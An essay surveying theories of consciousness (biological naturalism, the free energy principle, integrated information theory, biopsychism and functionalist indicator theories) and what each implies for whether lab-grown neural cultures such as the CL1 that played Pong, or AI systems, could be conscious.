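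Cultured neurons have real membranes, chemical signals and electrical fields, not simulated ones. Seth writes that building the brain mechanisms behind consciousness at the right level of detail would, by definition, produce consciousness. A culture reproduces the fine detail of those mechanisms, down to the molecules, but very little of their larger arrangement.

### Predicting the world and controlling the body

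So far, Seth has argued only that silicon might be unsuitable. His case that consciousness may depend on life starts from predictive processing, a family of theories about perception. On these theories, the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals, compares its predictions with the signals that arrive, and revises the guess to reduce the error. Seth holds that what we consciously perceive is the brain's current best guess.

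The brain also predicts conditions inside the body, such as heart rate, temperature and blood oxygen. It does this more to keep them where they should be than to find out what they are. A prediction can serve as a target, and the brain can correct an error by changing the body instead of its guess. Seth thinks this explains why emotions and moods feel different from sights. In his view, visual experience has objects laid out in space because it comes from working out what is in the world, while emotions feel good or bad because they come from controlling a body that can be doing well or badly.

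Seth also speculates that beneath all other experiences there may be a "ground state", a formless feeling of simply being alive. This would be unsettling for biocomputing, because such a state might not require learning, perception or anything to perceive. But he presents it as part of the experience of an organism that regulates itself, and he gives no evidence that it could occur in isolated tissue. The philosopher Bradford Saad wrote in his review, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, that the idea set off his detectors for nonsense.

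Each cell also works to stay alive by continually rebuilding its own parts and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Biologists call this autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. A car factory makes cars and a computer makes outputs, but neither makes itself. It is much harder to separate what a living cell does from what it is made of, because much of what it does is make itself.

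### The free energy principle

Seth connects cells to perception through the free energy principle. This is also the theory that inspired the feedback in the Pong experiment.

A living thing has to stay within narrow limits. A human body can spend decades near 37°C but can't survive for long at 45°C. If s is a sensory signal, such as a temperature reading, and p(s) is its probability under the organism's internal model, then the surprisal of s is −ln p(s). A reading with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of about 6.9. An organism that stays alive keeps its surprisal low on average.

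The trouble is that the organism has no direct access to p(s), since working it out would mean considering every possible cause of the signal. It does have access to the signal and to its own current guess about the cause, and these are enough to fix a different quantity, the variational free energy F:

F = −ln p(s) + D

Here D measures how far the current guess is from the best guess that the model allows, given the signal. D is zero for a perfect guess and positive for any other. It can never be negative, and therefore:

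F ≥ −ln p(s)

So free energy is a ceiling on surprisal, and an organism that keeps the ceiling low keeps its surprisal low too. It can do this by improving its guess, which reduces D, or by acting to get a less surprising signal, as when an overheated person moves into the shade. Under some standard assumptions, reducing free energy amounts to reducing prediction error, which is how the principle connects with theories of perception. (Seth's main text calls free energy an upper bound on entropy. As his own footnote explains, the bound is strictly on surprisal, and the long-run average of surprisal equals entropy only for a system in a steady state.)

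Nothing in this mathematics refers to consciousness or carbon. To connect it to biological naturalism, Seth proposes that the free energy in this formula and the free energy that cells use up in metabolism are "in some physical sense" the same. If so, the process that keeps a cell alive would be continuous with the process behind perception. This is the weakest part of the argument, and Seth says that researchers still dispute it. He relies partly on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase a bit of information. But silicon chips also erase bits and are subject to the same minimum, so the principle doesn't distinguish living systems from computers.

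### Five scenarios for artificial consciousness

Seth describes five ways artificial consciousness might come about, depending on what consciousness turns out to be. His conclusions are about AI, and the last column of the table extends them to a culture like the CL1's.

| Seth's scenario | What consciousness depends on | What follows for cultured neurons |
|---|---|---|
| **Naïve along for the ride** | Computation; it emerges as systems get smarter | Almost no concern, because cultures can do so little |
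| **Theory-based computational** | Particular computations, which somebody has to build in | Depends on what the network computes; living cells count for nothing extra |
| **Substrate-dependent computational** | Computations that only certain materials can carry out | The material may qualify, but the right computations may be missing |
| **Substrate-dependent, weak** | Functions that aren't computations, such as electrical fields and fine timing | The cells have some of these, though perhaps not in the right arrangement |
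| **Substrate-dependent, strong** | The properties of living material itself | The material qualifies; what else is necessary remains open |

Biological naturalism is compatible with any of the three substrate-dependent scenarios, and Seth leans towards the strong one. In that scenario, he writes, conscious AI would have to be alive, though not necessarily made of carbon compounds. A CL1 already contains living cells. Seth acknowledges that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

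### What Searle, Block and Godfrey-Smith think is missing from silicon

John Searle, the philosopher who named biological naturalism, said in his BBC lecture *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* (1984) that the behaviour of the brain's elements causes mental processes, and that the structure made up of those elements realises them. On his view, a computer running a program lacks the brain's causal powers. It manipulates symbols according to rules, and he thought that this alone could never produce understanding. He allowed that another material might have the same powers, but he never identified the features of neurons that supply them. His view therefore gives us no way to check whether a dish of neurons has enough of those powers.

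Block distinguishes a role from its realiser, the thing that performs it. A one-way valve's role is to let fluid through in only one direction, and its realiser is a flap of tissue in the heart but may be a steel disc in a pump. Computational functionalists identify consciousness with a role. According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), which summarises one of Block's papers, he thinks they have neglected the possibility that consciousness requires biological realisers. A functionalist could answer that the realisers themselves perform computations. Block concedes that there is room for argument here, but holds that at some lower level the realisers are not computational.

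One suggestion is that consciousness may depend on the way signals in a nervous system keep changing form, from an electrical pulse within a neuron to a chemical released between neurons and back again. A silicon chip has nothing like this. Godfrey-Smith, who reports the suggestion, thinks the arrangement may simply be good engineering. A purely chemical nervous system would be slow, while a purely electrical one would be fast but hard to rewire through experience. Evolution may have arrived at the mixture for those reasons, in which case the mixture needn't have any special connection with consciousness.

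Godfrey-Smith's own candidate for the relevant difference is the slow electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of a brain. *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (Godfrey-Smith, 2026) distinguishes these rhythms from the firing of individual neurons, which computers can copy fairly easily. The rhythms come from charged particles moving back and forth across cell membranes. The rhythms and the firing affect each other, but the rhythms are more than a large-scale description of the firing. A computer can run a model of these rhythms without its hardware having them.

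His favourite evidence comes from flies. In an experiment by Martyna Grabowska and colleagues, flies saw a large object and a small one flickering at different rates, and the researchers could tell from the flicker in a fly's brain activity which object it was attending to. Flies normally prefer the large object. When the researchers activated a reward circuit in connection with the small one, the flies tended to attend to that instead, and a fast brain rhythm synchronised with its flicker. Similar rhythms change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention in humans, bees and octopuses.

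That is a correlation, and Godfrey-Smith doesn't claim it is more. Many neuroscientists think that brain rhythms are a by-product, like the hum of an old computer. Better evidence would come from changing a rhythm and seeing what else changes. There is a little such evidence from humans, whose performance on memory tasks improved when a device on the scalp brought one slow rhythm into closer synchrony. But a rhythm could help with memory without being necessary for consciousness.

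Godfrey-Smith's view is also looser than biological naturalism as usually defined. He thinks artificial hardware might have the right rhythms if its parts had something like cell membranes, and that such a machine might not be fully alive. For him, being alive matters mainly because living nervous systems are the only things we know of that work this way.

### What a culture has and lacks

| Feature that silicon lacks | Who stresses it | Does a CL1-type culture have it? |
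|---|---|---|
| **Metabolism** | Seth | Yes, although the machine delivers the nutrients and clears the waste |
| **Self-producing cells** | Seth | Yes, cell by cell; the culture doesn't maintain a boundary of its own as a whole |
| **Electrochemical signalling** | Block | Yes |
| **Whole-brain dynamics** | Godfrey-Smith | Mostly not; neurons in a dish can fire in synchrony, but there is no brain for rhythms to coordinate |
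| **Regulation of a body** | Seth | No |

The culture has every feature in the table that one or two neurons can supply, but lacks most of those that require a brain or a body. Someone who accepts Block's suggestion therefore has more reason to take the CL1 seriously than someone who accepts Godfrey-Smith's view, though both doubt that a language model could be conscious.

On Seth's account, the last row counts most against a culture being conscious. An animal's brain predicts the state of the body in order to keep the body alive. In a CL1, pumps and heaters keep the neurons alive. The neurons' firing can move a paddle in a game, but it doesn't affect their food, temperature or oxygen. But Seth allows that consciousness might be biological without needing a body or an environment, and calls organoids "an interesting test case".

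### A necessary condition is only that

Treating life as necessary for consciousness excludes language models, but it doesn't show that a living culture is conscious. Being alive removes one reason for ruling out consciousness in the culture, as it also would for a dish of liver cells.

Going further requires knowing what separates conscious life from the rest. Seth raises this question but declines to address it, remarking only that some forms of life may not need to integrate many kinds of signals from the body and the world to survive. If that need is what distinguishes conscious life, a flat culture is not conscious, because it receives no information about a body.

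Even so, Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, wrote that we should be "more worried about the accidental emergence of consciousness in cerebral organoids" than in any new wave of language models. This is a comparison, so someone who thinks language models have almost no chance of being conscious can rank organoids above them and still think the chance for organoids is very small. The comparison also concerns organoids, not the flat cultures in most CL1s.

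Even people who lean towards biological naturalism can't automatically rank organoids above language models, because they may be wrong about the view. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 70% confident in biological naturalism and thinks that if it is false, a certain language model has a 10% chance of being conscious. The model's overall chance is then 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. Suppose the same person thinks an organoid could be conscious only if biological naturalism is true. The organoid is then more likely to be conscious than the model only if its chance under biological naturalism is above about 4%, since 0.7 × 0.043 is about 3%. Some people will find 4% reasonable for a large organoid with layers of different cell types, but Seth hasn't given the argument they would need to justify it for a flat culture.

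Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument for biological naturalism and calls it a minority view. But functionalism isn't a majority view either. According to Saad's review, only about a third of the philosophers who responded to a large 2020 survey accepted it.

### Two flavours of the view

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks neither side has a compelling case, complains that biological naturalists often leave it unclear what living things have that computers lack, and why it matters. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, he sorts their views into two kinds.

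On Flavour One, consciousness requires some ability or large-scale mental organisation that computers can't achieve, and biology matters because it makes that ability or organisation possible. Its defenders have to say what the ability or organisation is, show that consciousness needs it, and show that computers can't have it. The leading scientific candidates, such as sharing information widely within a system or monitoring the system's own states, look like things a computer could do. If frogs are conscious, a Flavour One theorist also has to maintain that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog in the required ability or organisation.

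On Flavour Two, a computer could match the frog in behaviour and overall mental organisation and still feel nothing, because it lacks some fine-grained biological process. Schwitzgebel objects that consciousness would then, strangely, make no difference to what a creature can do, since two creatures could learn, plan, talk and cooperate equally well while only one had any experience. He also argues from the possibility of intelligent aliens. Life has probably evolved elsewhere in very different materials, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if consciousness had arisen only in ours.

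Seth can partly answer the point about aliens because he denies that life must be based on carbon. The aliens in Schwitzgebel's example have evolved and are presumably alive, so Seth can accept that they are conscious. But once he grants that very different materials can support consciousness, he has to explain why a silicon chip is too different.

On Flavour One, living material matters for what it makes possible. A culture of neurons that plays Pong badly has achieved hardly any of that, so its poor performance is good evidence against consciousness. On Flavour Two, performance is a poor guide to either the presence or the absence of consciousness, so a culture's lack of ability is less reassuring. Schwitzgebel reads Searle as Flavour Two, Godfrey-Smith as Flavour One and Block as exploring both, though he warns that their views are often ambiguous. I would be cautious about classing Godfrey-Smith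 as Flavour One.

His 2026 essay mostly explores the idea that biology matters a great deal to feeling and much less to intelligence, which sounds closer to Flavour Two.

### Looking for the claim that matters

Saad (2024, *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*) asks which claim about biology would settle whether AI could be conscious. Many of the familiar claims are too narrow. For example, the claim that every experience is identical with some biological state would rule out conscious AI, but refuting it wouldn't show that conscious AI is possible. Experiences might be distinct from biological states and still arise only from them. They might also arise from a mixture of biological and non-biological conditions, such as a brain state together with the right relation to things in the environment.

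Saad proposes a weaker claim, the biological requirement, that covers all these possibilities. Under this requirement, anything that has experiences must, given the laws of nature, have biological states. Saad doesn't defend the requirement, but he thinks the debate should focus on it because most evidence linking consciousness to biology bears on AI through it.

The biological requirement is much less useful for biocomputing because a living culture trivially meets it, so the stronger claims that Saad sets aside become important. If experience arises from biological states alone, we need to know whether those states can occur in a dish. If experience also requires a suitable relation to a body or an environment, a culture might have the necessary biological states but lack that relation.

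In his later review of Seth, Saad borrows a schema from the philosopher Leonard Dung. Seth needs a feature that only living systems can have and that is necessary for consciousness. Saad and Dung think he gives no good reason to believe that the feature is necessary. Matthias Michel, another of the critics Saad quotes, observes that sponges, bacteria and yeast minimise free energy too, and that people under general anaesthesia go on digesting and fighting infections, so self-production continues without consciousness.

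A biological naturalist can reply that a condition may be necessary for consciousness and still be present without it. An anaesthetised patient's brain still gets oxygen, but human consciousness requires oxygen all the same. So Michel hasn't shown that self-production is unnecessary. But we know that oxygen is necessary because people lose consciousness without it, and no comparable experiment isolates self-production, since stopping it kills the cells. Michel's examples also count against treating a culture's metabolism as a sign of experience, because unconscious tissue has the same metabolism.

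### Are these features unique to life?

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner disputes the other half of the schema, arguing that most of the features Seth discusses are unique to living things only for now. Engineers already use predictive processing in AI systems, some neuromorphic chips (hardware modelled on nervous systems) run in continuous time, and Hinton proposed mortal computation with industry in mind. If self-maintenance was useful in evolution, it may be useful in machines too.

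Kleiner thinks this leaves biological naturalists with a dilemma. If they tie consciousness to one of these features, they may soon have to count some machines as conscious. If they avoid that by choosing whatever features machines don't yet have, they will have to keep changing their minds as technology advances.

Seth could accept the first option without much damage to his view. He already says that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like living things, and a machine that really produced and maintained itself might count as alive in his sense. But he would lose the neat division between organisms and artefacts. The CL1 already blurs that division by combining human neurons with ordinary electrodes and software. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth's article, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone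 can set convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of.

Kleiner's own solution is to define biological naturalism without mentioning life. He generalises functionalism as the view that some formal description, such as a program or a set of equations, captures the organisation that all creatures capable of pain share. Biological naturalism is then the claim that no such description exists. He infers that artificial systems can't be conscious in virtue of what they are, to the extent that building them requires a formal description.

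That qualification matters for a biocomputer because engineers build a chip from a complete description, whereas a culture's neurons grow their own connections and nobody specifies the network in advance. Kleiner's definition therefore excludes digital AI much more clearly than it excludes a CL1. The definition also has a practical drawback, because if conscious organisms share no describable organisation, researchers have no particular organisation to look for in a culture.

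## Theories that look to physical structure or to single cells

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, holds that consciousness depends on a particular physical organisation, whether or not the system is alive. It counts against consciousness in conventional computers almost as strongly as Seth's biological naturalism does, but because of how their parts are connected. Living neurons are better candidates because they are connected differently, but silicon parts connected in the same way as the neurons would be equally good candidates.

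### What the theory measures

Tononi starts from experience and asks what a physical system must be like to have it, whereas most theories start from the brain and ask which processes go with experience. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) list five properties they think every experience has: it exists for whoever is having it, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite limits and has an internal structure. They then infer a physical requirement from each property.

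The theory treats a system as a set of units with a few possible states each, such as neurons that fire or stay silent. A table gives the probability of each next state of the system given each current state. Filling it in properly would require putting the system into every state and observing what followed. The table describes the system's cause-effect power, which is the ability of its units to affect and be affected by one another. No other property of the units counts, including what they are made of.

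The next step is to find the partition that makes the least difference. Each partition is tested by replacing the signals between the parts with random noise and measuring how much less the system's present state then reveals about its past and future. The smallest loss is the system's integrated information, φ (small phi). If some partition causes no loss, the system is not a single whole.

Finally, a set of units is conscious only if its φ is higher than that of every set that overlaps with it. Such a set is called a complex. Without this rule, a brain and the same brain minus one neuron could count as two conscious beings. A second quantity, Φ (big phi), sums up the causal structure inside the complex and is supposed to measure the amount of consciousness.

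### Two units in a loop and two in a chain

Suppose units A and B are both on, and at each step each copies the other's current state. Both will certainly be on at the next step. In version 4.0 of the theory, the formula for effects is:

φ_e = p · log₂(p / p_cut)

Here p is the probability of the next state that the system specifies, and p_cut is the probability of that state after a cut. A similar formula applies to causes, and the theory uses the lower of the two results.

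If we cut both connections, each unit receives noise and has a 1/2 chance of being on. The chance that both are on falls from 1 to 1/4, so φ_e = 1 · log₂(4) = 2. The result for causes is also 2. Cutting only one connection gives 1. To find the weakest point, Albantakis and colleagues divide each cut's loss by the largest loss possible for that cut, which here equals the number of connections cut. Every cut therefore ties at 1, and they break ties by using the larger loss, so the loop scores 2 "ibits", the theory's unit. Each unit alone scores 0 because it doesn't affect itself, so the pair is a complex.

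If we remove the connection from B to A, B still copies A, but A switches on and off at random. In the next state B is on and A is either on or off, so each possible next state has a probability of 1/2. B sends no signals to A, so cutting the signals in that direction leaves this probability unchanged, and φ_e = 1/2 · log₂(1) = 0. The chain as a whole scores zero even though A still controls B.

Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, explain why the cuts have to be one-directional. A part that receives signals but never sends any cannot affect the rest of the system, so it doesn't belong to the whole. For the same reason, any larger network in which some units have no route back to the others has zero integrated information, however impressive its output.

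### Why a culture scores and a processor hardly does

The connections a culture grows will almost certainly include loops, so IIT should give at least some groups of its cells a score above zero. Talavera and Ulmann (2025), in *Brain Organoid Computing*, call IIT the only widely acknowledged theory on which brain organoids could be conscious to some degree. They also describe it as a theory about systems that integrate information and learn independently. But IIT does not require learning, so a culture that never improved at Pong could score as high as one that did.

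Under the theory, silent neurons still contribute as long as they could fire, according to Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*. The culture in an idle CL1 would therefore still be a candidate for consciousness.

None of this shows that 200,000 neurons would form one conscious whole. In simulations from *System Integrated Information*, making one of four units noisy roughly halved the information available for the network to integrate. A network of two tightly linked pairs, with weak links between them, integrated only 21% of its information, compared with 48% for an evenly connected one. A network of eight units split into three complexes, and the one with the highest score was a single unit that mostly drove itself. Cultured neurons are noisy and unevenly connected, so a culture might well split into many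 small complexes. In an assembloid, the obvious place for a split is between the organoids.

The theory also suggests where a biocomputer's conscious part would end, if it had one. The electrodes between the tissue and the software are a very narrow link compared with the connections among the neurons, so the maximum probably lies within the tissue, with the software as part of its surroundings.

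A standard processor scores much lower on Φ. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compared small simulated networks with a simple computer that reproduced their behaviour exactly. One network had four units and formed a single complex. The computer needed 117 units to simulate it and took eight steps to reproduce each step of the network. The computer as a whole had a Φ of zero, and it broke up into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less. These complexes stayed much the same when the computer was programmed to simulate a different network.

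The computer breaks up into smaller parts because its signals pass through a few shared bottlenecks, where a cut makes little difference. A larger machine of the same design would break up for the same reason, even if it simulated every neuron in a human brain. The same conclusion would therefore apply to a language model and a spreadsheet running on the same processor.

That verdict concerns the processor's design, not silicon itself. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain with a causal structure very like ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues leave the question open for neuromorphic chips, which have fewer bottlenecks. Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, takes IIT to imply that some current AI systems are slightly conscious and that highly conscious ones would be easy to design. In a conventional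 computer, though, any slight consciousness would belong to fragments of the hardware, not to the AI program as a whole.

### Conscious grids

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a plain grid of logic gates, each connected to its neighbours, can have an arbitrarily high Φ if it is big enough, even if every gate is switched off and the grid does nothing. If Φ is the amount of consciousness, a large enough idle grid would be more conscious than a person.

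Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), including Seth, don't commit themselves to IIT, but in *Integrated information theory* they defend it by denying that a high Φ simply means more consciousness. An idle grid's experience would never change and would contain only a sense of empty space, because IIT's supporters associate grid-like networks with the experience of spatial extent. Barrett and colleagues therefore consider the grid minimally conscious at any size.

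This makes the grid less of a problem for the theory, but the theory still implies that a switched-off circuit has an experience, and Φ becomes a poor guide to how much an experience matters. A flat culture whose neurons connect mostly to their neighbours is also somewhat grid-like. If it had an experience, the theory might lead us to expect it to be more like experiencing a vague expanse than a game of Pong.

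### A measure nobody can calculate

Nobody can check these predictions by calculating φ for a culture. *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (2017) notes that there are 2^(N−1) − 1 ways to cut N units into two parts. That is 7 ways for four units, but a number with more than 60,000 digits for 200,000 neurons. Version 4.0 also requires considering the direction of each cut and divisions into more than two parts, and repeating the search for every overlapping set of neurons. The calculation was manageable for the 117-unit computer because it has bottlenecks that allow shortcuts, which a densely connected culture lacks.

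Barrett and colleagues raise a deeper problem, which faster computers wouldn't solve. The formulas for φ assume that a system's next state depends only on its present one, but neurons also respond to their recent history. For example, a connection that has just been very active may be temporarily weaker. Barrett and colleagues conclude that φ has no defined value for a brain, and the same objection applies to a culture. Nobody has calculated φ for any real physical system, including processors, since the 117-unit computer was an idealised model.

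Researchers can measure related quantities, such as the perturbational complexity index used with unresponsive patients, but Barrett and colleagues argue that these are proxies for φ, not approximations to it. An approximation needs a well-defined target and a limit on the error. The verdicts on cultures and processors are therefore inferences from wiring. They are reasonable if the theory is right, but they don't establish whether a CL1 contains one sizeable complex or thousands of negligible ones.

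In *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids*, Owen, Huang and colleagues (2023) apply IIT and two other theories to organoids. They caution that a theory could be right about human brains and still not apply to organoids.

### Electromagnetic fields

Electromagnetic-field theories locate consciousness in the field that many neurons generate together. Barrett and colleagues discuss a proposal to rebuild IIT around such fields, partly because physics describes the world in terms of continuous fields, while IIT needs separate units. Under this proposal, neurons allow a complex field to form, and the field's shape determines the experience.

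A researcher with this view would look for an intricate, changing field across the tissue, and would learn little from a count of spikes. A flat culture seems a poor candidate for consciousness because its neurons point in all directions, so their fields should partly cancel out, whereas many neurons in the cortex lie parallel and their fields add up. An organoid with aligned layers of cells would be a better candidate. Processors generate fields too, so a theory of this kind wouldn't rule out consciousness in them just because they are made of silicon. However, engineers design chips to stop the field around one wire from disturbing its neighbours.

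### Cells that feel on their own

Biopsychists hold that all living things are conscious, so they would call a culture conscious however its cells are connected. The psychologist Arthur Reber defends a version of this view in *The First Minds* (2019), arguing that experience began with the first cells. A bacterium detects chemicals, keeps a brief record of their concentration and swims towards food and away from poisons. Reber takes such abilities as signs of a very simple mind.

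Reber also argues that theories on which consciousness appears at some level of complexity can't explain why it appears there and not slightly earlier. He places the start of consciousness at the first cell to avoid this problem, but he still has to explain why that cell felt something when the chemistry before it did not. The bacterium's behaviour doesn't settle the matter either, because biologists can explain it by known chemical reactions.

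In *Transformer* (2022), the biochemist Nick Lane suggests more specifically that feelings may originate in the electromagnetic fields produced by the voltages across some of a cell's membranes. Cells use these voltages, called membrane potentials, to capture energy. A membrane potential can be about 150 millivolts across a membrane about five millionths of a millimetre thick, which gives a field of about 30 million volts per metre. Lane's reason is that the fields reflect how well the cell is doing, which could explain why the simplest feelings would concern survival. But a fuel gauge also reflects how well an engine is supplied, so Lane needs a further argument to show that the cell's fields are felt.

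On these views, a neural culture is no more special than yeast or a liver organoid, whose cells also have membrane potentials. The kidney cells in the Pong experiment would have had feelings too. A sachet of baker's yeast contains tens of billions of cells, while a CL1 starts with about 200,000 neurons. If the level of concern depended on the number of feeling cells, the yeast in a bakery would therefore be a far more serious concern than the neurons in a data centre.

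A biopsychist would need to add a further claim to single out biocomputing: either that neurons feel more than other cells, or that a network of them can become a single subject. Lane's proposal doesn't support the first claim by itself, because all cells have membrane potentials. The second requires a theory of how cells combine, and IIT is one of the few that include a rule for this. But that rule conflicts with the idea that every cell feels, because if the whole culture is a complex, its neurons can't also have separate experiences.

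### Whether tiny experiences matter

IIT is also over-inclusive. Barrett and colleagues accept that it implies conscious systems throughout space, almost all of them with almost no content. The liquid around the neurons would be minimally conscious too. They suggest that anyone uncomfortable with this could call the minimal cases "proto-consciousness" and reserve "consciousness" for systems with a much richer structure. But they don't say where the boundary should be, so we couldn't use the distinction to classify a culture.

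Even a precise boundary wouldn't show that a culture could suffer. Albantakis and colleagues leave mood and emotion out of the essential properties of experience because they think an experience without either is conceivable. A complex could therefore be conscious without being sentient. Barrett and colleagues doubt that IIT can capture the capacity for suffering.

*Neural Organoids* (2026) raises a related problem for panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. Even if tiny experiences combine into larger ones like ours, the tiny ones might matter morally only slightly, or they might not matter at all because nothing in them is good or bad for anyone. Kreitmair, in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research*, rejects the broader assumption that moral status and research protections should rise with the degree of consciousness. If she is right,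 we couldn't work out how to treat a CL1 even from an exact value of its Φ.

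## Why functionalist theories rate small neural cultures as low-risk

Functionalism holds that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, but it doesn't specify which organisation produces consciousness, so it can't by itself settle whether a dish of neurons is conscious. Several scientific theories try to specify this. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long et al., 2023) surveys prominent ones to assess AI systems and derives "indicator properties" from them, which are features that make a system a better candidate for consciousness if the theory behind them is right. The same method works for cultured neurons. The culture that played Pong is the obvious one to test because its set-up is the best documented.

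### Four theories and a culture that plays Pong

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, starts from the fact that a brain does many things at once, most of them unconsciously. In the theory, specialised systems such as those for vision, speech and movement compete for access to a workspace that can hold very little at a time. The workspace broadcasts the winning information to all the systems, and that information is what the person is conscious of. Someone who becomes conscious of a smell of smoke can mention it, remember it and run from it because the systems for speech, memory and movement have all received the information.

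According to Owen and colleagues, an organoid would need specialised systems, something that served as the workspace, and two-way connections between them to satisfy global workspace theory. These parts wouldn't have to resemble the ones in a human brain as long as they did the same jobs.

The Pong culture seems to have a few such parts, since it had a sensory area and two "motor regions". But the researchers created these regions by deciding what each electrode was for. The tissue underneath was the same mixture of cells everywhere. There was also nothing to compete for a workspace, because the only information coming in was where the ball was and whether the paddle had hit it. Neurons in a dish do sometimes fire in bursts that sweep across the whole network, which looks a little like a broadcast. A burst that recruits every cell carries hardly any information, though, and a flat culture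 has no separate systems to make use of it. (An epileptic seizure that spreads through the brain is also a very widespread signal, and it usually abolishes consciousness.)

*A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) compares several published versions of workspace theory. Some require the workspace to broadcast to every module, while another requires only that it interact with some of them. The versions also differ on whether the workspace must process information or can simply pass it on. A small neural culture fits all of them poorly because they all require modules.

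According to higher-order theories, consciousness depends on a system representing its own states. *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) illustrates this with visual masking. If an experimenter flashes an arrow and quickly follows it with another image, people say they never saw the arrow, yet it still affects how fast they react. On a higher-order theory, the brain represented the arrow but not the fact that it was seeing one. For a culture to be conscious on this view, some of its neurons would have to track what other neurons were representing. One group of cells affecting another isn't enough, and nobody has reported more than that in a culture. In a CL1, a software decoder tracks the tissue's states.

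According to neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, consciousness requires a model of attention. The brain keeps a rough model of where its limbs are, and Graziano thinks it keeps a similar model of its attention. In his account, we believe we have an inner, ineffable awareness because that is how the model depicts attention. Doerig and colleagues explain that the model has to depict what attention is as well as where it is directed. A Pong culture has very little to attend to, because the software chooses and delivers a single stream of signals. Without any control of attention, the culture has nothing for such a model to describe.

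Recurrent processing theory, associated with the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, requires less for consciousness. When light reaches the eye, signals first run forward through the brain's visual areas, which unconsciously pick out features and categories. Later areas then send signals back to earlier ones, and the person consciously sees something. *Machine Consciousness as Pseudoscience* (2024), which is hostile to the idea of conscious machines, describes this feedback as serving perceptual organisation, such as separating an object from its background. The culture almost certainly has feedback loops, but it has no perceptual areas for them to connect, and a handful of pulse rates contains no scene to organise.

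| Theory | Organisation it requires | What the Pong culture has | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Global workspace** | Specialised modules that compete for a limited workspace, which broadcasts to them | One sheet of similar cells, with regions that exist only in the software | Very low |
| **Higher-order** | Representations of the system's own states | Cells that affect one another; no sign that any of them monitor the rest | Very low |
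| **Attention schema** | A model of the system's own attention | No control of attention to model | Very low |
| **Recurrent processing** | Feedback within organised perceptual areas | Feedback, but no perceptual areas | Low, unless any feedback will do |

Butlin and colleagues also cover predictive processing, the account of perception that Seth builds on. It is harder to check for, because the Pong cultures could have improved at the game without any cells generating predictions.

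An organoid does somewhat better than a flat culture on these tests, but *Neural Organoids* concludes that even cortical organoids lack the differentiated structure that most empirically grounded theories presuppose.

### The simulation argument

Suppose programmers simulated every neuron and connection in one CL1 culture and let the simulation play Pong. If consciousness depends only on organisation, the simulation and the culture should get the same risk rating, even though the culture's cells are human. Few people would worry about the simulation's welfare, so a functionalist shouldn't worry much about the culture's either.

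Simulations of roughly this size already exist. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fruit fly's brain with more than 125,000 simple spiking units, connected according to a map of a real fly's wiring. The model attracted interest as a scientific tool, but very little concern about its welfare.

The first half of the argument is sound if functionalism is true, though a biological naturalist rejects the premise that organisation is all that matters. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) accept something close to this premise. They propose that systems with the same informational properties should get the same description whatever they are made of. They sort systems into those that merely react, those that also have memory, and those whose own activity changes the rules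 by which they respond. A culture that adapts to Pong plausibly belongs in the third class, and so would a faithful simulation of it. Kagan and colleagues add that an equal description doesn't imply equal moral status.

The step from "few people worry" to "there is little to worry about" is much weaker. Many people are relaxed about simulated neurons because they think software can't feel anything, but a functionalist can't use that reason. Someone worried about the culture could also reverse the argument and conclude that we should worry about the simulation. The argument shows that the two should get the same risk rating, but to show that this rating is low, a functionalist still has to check their organisation, as in the table above.

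A simple model neuron that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold leaves out most of what a real neuron does. According to *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, reproducing the input-output behaviour of a single pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, took an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers. A culture of 200,000 neurons may therefore do more processing than its cell count suggests, and a faithful model of it would be much larger than the fly simulation. But richer processing inside each cell wouldn't supply the broadcasting and self-monitoring that matter for the four theories, because these depend on how groups of neurons interact.

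### How small can a conscious network be?

The low rating is hardest to defend under recurrent processing theory. If feedback alone is enough for consciousness, a small neural culture is conscious, and so is almost any other system. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) point out in *Consciousness & the small network argument* that two neurons connected to each other already form a recurrent system.

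They argue that for most theories of consciousness, it is possible to describe a tiny network that meets the stated criteria but that hardly anyone would call conscious. Some theories are based on competition between groups of neurons that settles into a stable, self-reinforcing state. Seven neurons can do that, with three receiving input, three competing, and one controlling how closely an input must match what the network has stored. Three neurons can fire in synchrony, and a thermostat closes the loop between perception and action with the equivalent of two neurons.

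Doerig and colleagues apply the argument to global workspace theory. Two neurons connected to a small recurrent hub would meet the theory's basic description, because the hub can receive information from either neuron and send it to both. They say the immune system could also count as having a workspace. The same problem arises for higher-order theories if a higher-order representation is just a second stage of computation that takes the first stage's output as input, since a very short program can do that.

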